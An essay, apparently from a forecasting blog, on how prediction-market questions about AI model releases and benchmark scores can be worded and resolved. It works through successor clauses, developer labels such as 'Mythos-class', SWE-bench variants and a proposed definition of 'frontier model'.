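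A question may name a model that is never released. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, hosted *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?*, which referred to a leaderboard on which users vote between two models' answers. Anthropic went on to Opus 4 without releasing a Claude 3.5 Opus. The question's author ruled that Opus 4 did not count, so the market would probably end as "N/A", which returns the bets. One trader objected that even Opus 4 scored lower than GPT-5, by 1421 to 1432, and that this was surely enough for a "No".

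The author had foreseen the problem for GPT-5. If OpenAI changed its naming scheme, "GPT-5" would mean the model that the company had mentioned in a particular blog post. The author made no such provision for Claude 3.5 Opus.

### Successor clauses

Question writers usually allow for a name change by accepting either the expected name or a successor. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about 2023, *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, a model with another name could count if it succeeded GPT-4, but an update such as GPT-4.5 could not. The crowd's final forecast was 2%, and OpenAI released no such model that year.

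That clause would have worked if OpenAI had given its next big model an entirely new name, but it would not have helped with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Under that name the model counts as an update, but it would have counted as a new generation if OpenAI had called it GPT-5.

Polymarket, where people bet real money, used a similar clause in "Claude 5 released by...?". The rules accepted a product explicitly named Claude 5 or one "recognized as a successor to Claude 4", but excluded Claude 4.5. Accrue's *Claude 5 released by…?* shows ten markets with different deadlines and $3.8 million in total volume.

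Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose name contains both "Claude" and "5" but not "Claude 5". According to Struct, which tracks Polymarket trades, "Yes" shares in the June 12 market traded at 88 to 99.9 cents within hours of the release. The June 30 market, with $1.24 million in volume, stood at 100% "Yes". These prices are not a written ruling, but 99.9 cents implies that traders saw about a one-in-a-thousand chance that Polymarket would reject Fable 5. Anthropic later described the model as bringing "5th-generation intelligence", which supports the traders' reading.

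The clause worked here largely because of the 5 in the name. Without the 5, a judge would have had to decide whether the step was "similar to the progression from Claude 2 to Claude 3", and scores would have been little help. The rules accepted Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points above Opus 4.8 on the ECI, but excluded Opus 4.6, which had scored 5.0 points above Opus 4.5.

Manifold's *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date* used a third wording, which accepted other names for "a model generally expected to be called Claude 5". The answer therefore depends on what people expected before the release, which is hard to establish afterward. The market's rules on access were much more precise. Open waiting lists counted, but invitations and research programs did not, and a ban in one country would not prevent a "Yes".

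Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, required "a model called Claude 5 or greater". The rules reproduced in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* list OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, presumably because of a copying error. Kalshi bars employees of its sources from trading, so this rule applied to OpenAI's staff and not to Anthropic's. A separate ban on trading with inside information would still have covered Anthropic employees who knew the release date.

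### When the developer's label decides

After Fable 5, Polymarket opened a market on the next "Mythos-class" model. According to Struct, a model would qualify if its official name included "Mythos" or if Anthropic officially described it as "Mythos-class" or similar. It also had to be open to the general public. These criteria are easier to judge than a successor clause, because the judge only has to read Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had already used the label when it introduced Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use".

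But the company can decide the answer to such a question by its choice of one adjective. If Anthropic had released a much better model under a new class name, the answer could have been "No".

Small differences between rules about Mythos also produced opposite results, as the table shows. The Kalshi rows come from Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026), and the Polymarket result comes from Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?*

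| Market | June 9: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | September 1: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: a Claude Mythos model by June 9 | Yes | – |
| Kalshi: a model called Mythos, released to the public | did not count | did not count |
| Kalshi: the next model in the Mythos tier, including Fable models | excluded by name | Yes |

Polymarket probably accepted Fable 5 as a Mythos model. Its later market on when Anthropic would restore access to Fable 5 described the model as "also known as 'Claude Mythos'", according to Struct. Kalshi's first market required both the Mythos name and public access, but only the Fable models were public. Four of that market's deadlines settled "No".

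Some traders read the rules too late, and within an hour of the September announcement, the contract for a public Mythos model by the end of the year traded between 13 and 39 cents. Hari's rough estimate was 21%, which he got by multiplying an 85% chance of another release in the tier by a 25% chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name.

In the case of GPT-6, two Kalshi markets make it possible to calculate what traders thought of the name. One paid if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater", and the other if it released the model it had been calling Astra. If the only likely GPT-6 was Astra, then

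P(named GPT-6, given a release) = P(GPT-6 released) / P(Astra released)

*GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) records how prices changed on September 2 for contracts on a release before October 1. That morning, the GPT-6 contract traded at 17 cents while every Astra contract stayed at 93 or above, which implied a chance below 20% that a model released by then would be called GPT-6. By the afternoon, the GPT-6 contract was at about 88 cents and the Astra contract at about 98.5, and dividing the first price by the second gives an implied chance of 89%. Hari found no statement from OpenAI that explained the change. Six AI models that saw the public record but not the prices gave the name a median chance of 39%. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a name that satisfied the rules of both contracts.

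The GPT-6 price that morning would have badly misled anyone who used it as a forecast of AI progress. The Astra market avoided this by identifying the model through a dated document. It counted any release confirmed to share the underlying model OpenAI had disclosed on August 1, "regardless of the commercial name". Question writers can copy this only after a developer has disclosed a model, and someone still has to confirm that the released model is the same one.

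### Barnett's three tests

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, tried to define a model that OpenAI had not yet disclosed. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* concerns SWE-bench, a test with 2,294 software problems from 12 Python projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. Barnett defined the "next major release" as OpenAI's next model to meet at least one of three conditions:

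- OpenAI staff consistently call it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.
- A credible source estimates that its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.
- More than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers consider it the successor to GPT-4, if Barnett holds a poll.

The table applies the conditions to GPT-4.5 and o3.

| | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Name | yes | no |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | probably | unknown |
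| Poll | only if Barnett held one | only if Barnett held one |
| OpenAI's score on SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 69.1% |
| Answer if this is the model | No | Yes, if the score counts |

GPT-4.5's name is enough to qualify it, and it would probably qualify by compute too. OpenAI did not publish a figure, but Lambert's guess of ten times GPT-4's compute would put it above 10^26, because GPT-4 was above 10^25. For o3, OpenAI wrote only that it had added "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute in reinforcement learning, and we can't calculate the total without a starting figure.

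Read literally, the question resolves "No", because GPT-4.5 came first. But OpenAI had announced o3, with a score of 71.7%, in December 2024, months before it released either model. If a credible source had put o3 above 10^26 FLOP and the judge had counted from the announcement, o3 would have been the next major model and the answer could have been "Yes". The result could also have changed if Barnett's followers had chosen GPT-4o in the May 2024 poll, because the question would then have been about GPT-4o and later models would have been irrelevant.

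This is a weakness of joining the conditions with "or". Each extra condition makes it less likely that no model will ever qualify, but more likely that the first to qualify will be one nobody had in mind. Requiring two of the three conditions would make that kind of mistaken match less likely, but would increase the risk that no model qualifies.

The benchmark's name was also a problem. Barnett specified the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 problems, but OpenAI reported results on 477 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set checked by people. OpenAI had developed the smaller set partly because tests in the original often rejected correct solutions.

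This makes little difference for GPT-4.5. It solved about 181 of the 477 checked problems, so it would have had to solve 967 of the other 1,817, or 53%, to pass 50% overall. That is very unlikely for a model that solved only 38% of the checked ones. o3 solved about 330 of the checked problems, or 69.1%, and would have needed 45% of the rest. It might have managed that, but the rest include the faulty problems, so a "Yes" isn't guaranteed.

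A trader commenting on Manifold asked whether "standard testing conditions" allowed any scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task) as long as OpenAI published the result. The creator of another Manifold question, *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, proposed switching from the full set to Verified and offered to drop the idea if most traders objected. Such a vote can be fair, but it lets people with money at stake choose the test.

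Barnett's question was still open in July 2025, almost five months after GPT-4.5's release, and "Yes" stood at 65%. That is strangely high if the literal answer was already "No". Perhaps traders expected Barnett to wait for GPT-5, or perhaps the figure meant little because only 15 people had traded. It is unclear whether Barnett later resolved the question.

### Questions that name no model

A question writer can avoid these problems by asking for the best score that any model reaches by a given date. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made such forecasts for the end of 2025.

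| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were quite good. Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 70–87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark. The questions didn't require anyone to decide whether GPT-5 was the successor to GPT-4 or to o3.

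The judges had to make other decisions, though. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. A "best score" is only the best among the models someone has tested. Some forecasters predicted low scores on Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing evidence that their models were good at hacking.

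In July, an update also altered most of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, and Epoch AI raised the final result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its review. For FrontierMath, the survey gave participants a starting score of about 24%, OpenAI's own result for o3, but the final answer came from Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored at most 18.7%. The forecasters were therefore predicting the change between two different measurements. The survey also included a question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question had no answer.

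Careful rules solve only some of these problems. Manifold's question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* excluded scores from systems that make several attempts and use the benchmark's own tests to pick the best one. It also sensibly provided for adjusting a score if a model had trained on the answers, but no formula gives the size of the adjustment, so the judge would have to choose it.

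Benchmarks also become less useful over time. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after it found problems with the remaining tasks. By September 2026 the top three models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, and Vals AI no longer tested new models on it. A question about the best score in 2027 would have been almost pointless, even if the judge could find a score.

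More importantly, a best-score question is not about any particular model. A result of 80.9% doesn't show how big an improvement OpenAI's latest model was, how much the winning model cost or whether the public could use it, which are often the things people want to forecast.

Polymarket's markets on which company has the "best AI model" at the end of a month partly avoid the problem of changing model names, because the answer is a company. They specify a date and, according to Orrery, use the highest rank on the Arena leaderboard as the measure. They don't cover price or second place, and a leaderboard based on votes may favor answers people like over correct ones.

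### A definition for question writers

A better definition of "frontier model" for forecasting would combine access, capability and price, and use names only to identify developers. The version below has blanks for each question's details.

1. **Access and price.** On [date], anyone in [country] could use the model without individual vetting or an invitation, and its developer published a standard price per token.
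2. **Capability.** The model scored no more than three points below the best model that met condition 1, on [index], with each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Every model that meets conditions 1 and 2 is a frontier model.
3. **Developer.** The leading frontier model of [developer] is the one with the highest score. Any other frontier model from that developer within one point of it is tied with it.
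4. **Tie-break.** Among tied models, the one with the highest standard output price leads. If the prices are equal, the most recent one leads.
5. **Judge.** [Named person or organization] reads the scores seven days after [date], saves a copy and decides any dispute. If [index] is no longer available, the judge uses [second index].

A question about whether any frontier model can do something needs only conditions 1, 2 and 5. The other two are for questions about one developer's best model, such as "Will OpenAI's leading frontier model on June 30, 2027 score above 50% on this test?"

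The rule uses price only to break ties between one developer's models, where price is most reliable. It needs a tie-break because scores are often too close to matter. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5 was less than a point above Claude Opus 5, which cost half as much and, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, was better at many tasks. The tie-break picks Fable 5 because it was more expensive. A question writer who cares about value for money could pick the cheaper model, Opus 5. If the question is about price, the most recent model should win the tie, so that the rule doesn't favor expensive ones.

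The table tests the definition on three difficult models. It uses the ECI for GPT-4.5 and Mythos 5, and the October version of the Artificial Analysis index for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Model | Date of check | Public access | Points behind the best | Frontier model? | Developer's leading frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | March 1, 2025 | yes | about 5 | no | o1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October 31, 2026 | yes | 3 | yes | GPT-6 Astra |
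| Claude Mythos 5 | June 10, 2026 | no | – | no | Claude Fable 5 |

GPT-4.5 doesn't meet the capability rule. Its very high price doesn't change that, because the tie-break on price applies only to models within a point of each other. A looser capability rule, such as one with a long time lag, would have included it.

GPT-6.1 Sol qualifies despite its low price, but it would have failed if Artificial Analysis had scored it one point lower, which is why the judge has to save the scores on a fixed day. Sol also shows why ties should go to the more expensive model. At the end of September, Sol was one point behind Astra, so the two were tied and Astra led because of its higher price. In October the gap was two points and Astra led on score. If ties had gone to the cheaper model, OpenAI's leading frontier model would have changed from Sol to Astra between the two dates, although neither model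 had changed.

Mythos 5 fails only the access condition, because customers need Anthropic's approval to use it. That is the right result for a question about what the public can use, and the same underlying model still counts through Fable 5. A question about the most dangerous capabilities in existence should drop the access condition. The judge would then need scores for a model that few people can test, and Fable 5's scores would be a poor substitute in biology and hacking because of its fallback model.

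The Mythos 5 test also shows that a developer can have no frontier model under this definition. Anthropic had none from June 12 to July 1, when nobody could use Fable 5 and Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.8, was about four points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had none in November after Fable 5.2 launched with 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, eight more than Astra. OpenAI's next models came out eight days later. The question therefore has to specify what happens if the developer has no frontier model on the chosen date. Usually the best choice is to use the developer's highest-scoring public model, since forecasters would rather have an answer about a slightly weaker model than no answer.

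No author will think of every such case. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, whose rules also counted a leader who was "prevented from fulfilling his duties". That might cover one who missed a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator. A detail just as trivial caused a real dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, in which the rapper Cardi B danced but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi decided the rules were too ambiguous to tell whether this was a "performance" and settled at the last price, 26 cents for "Yes". Polymarket's contract, with more than $10 million in volume, initially resolved to "Yes", and traders disputed it. If the rules had named a judge, bettors would have known in advance whose reading counted, though the word itself would have been no clearer.
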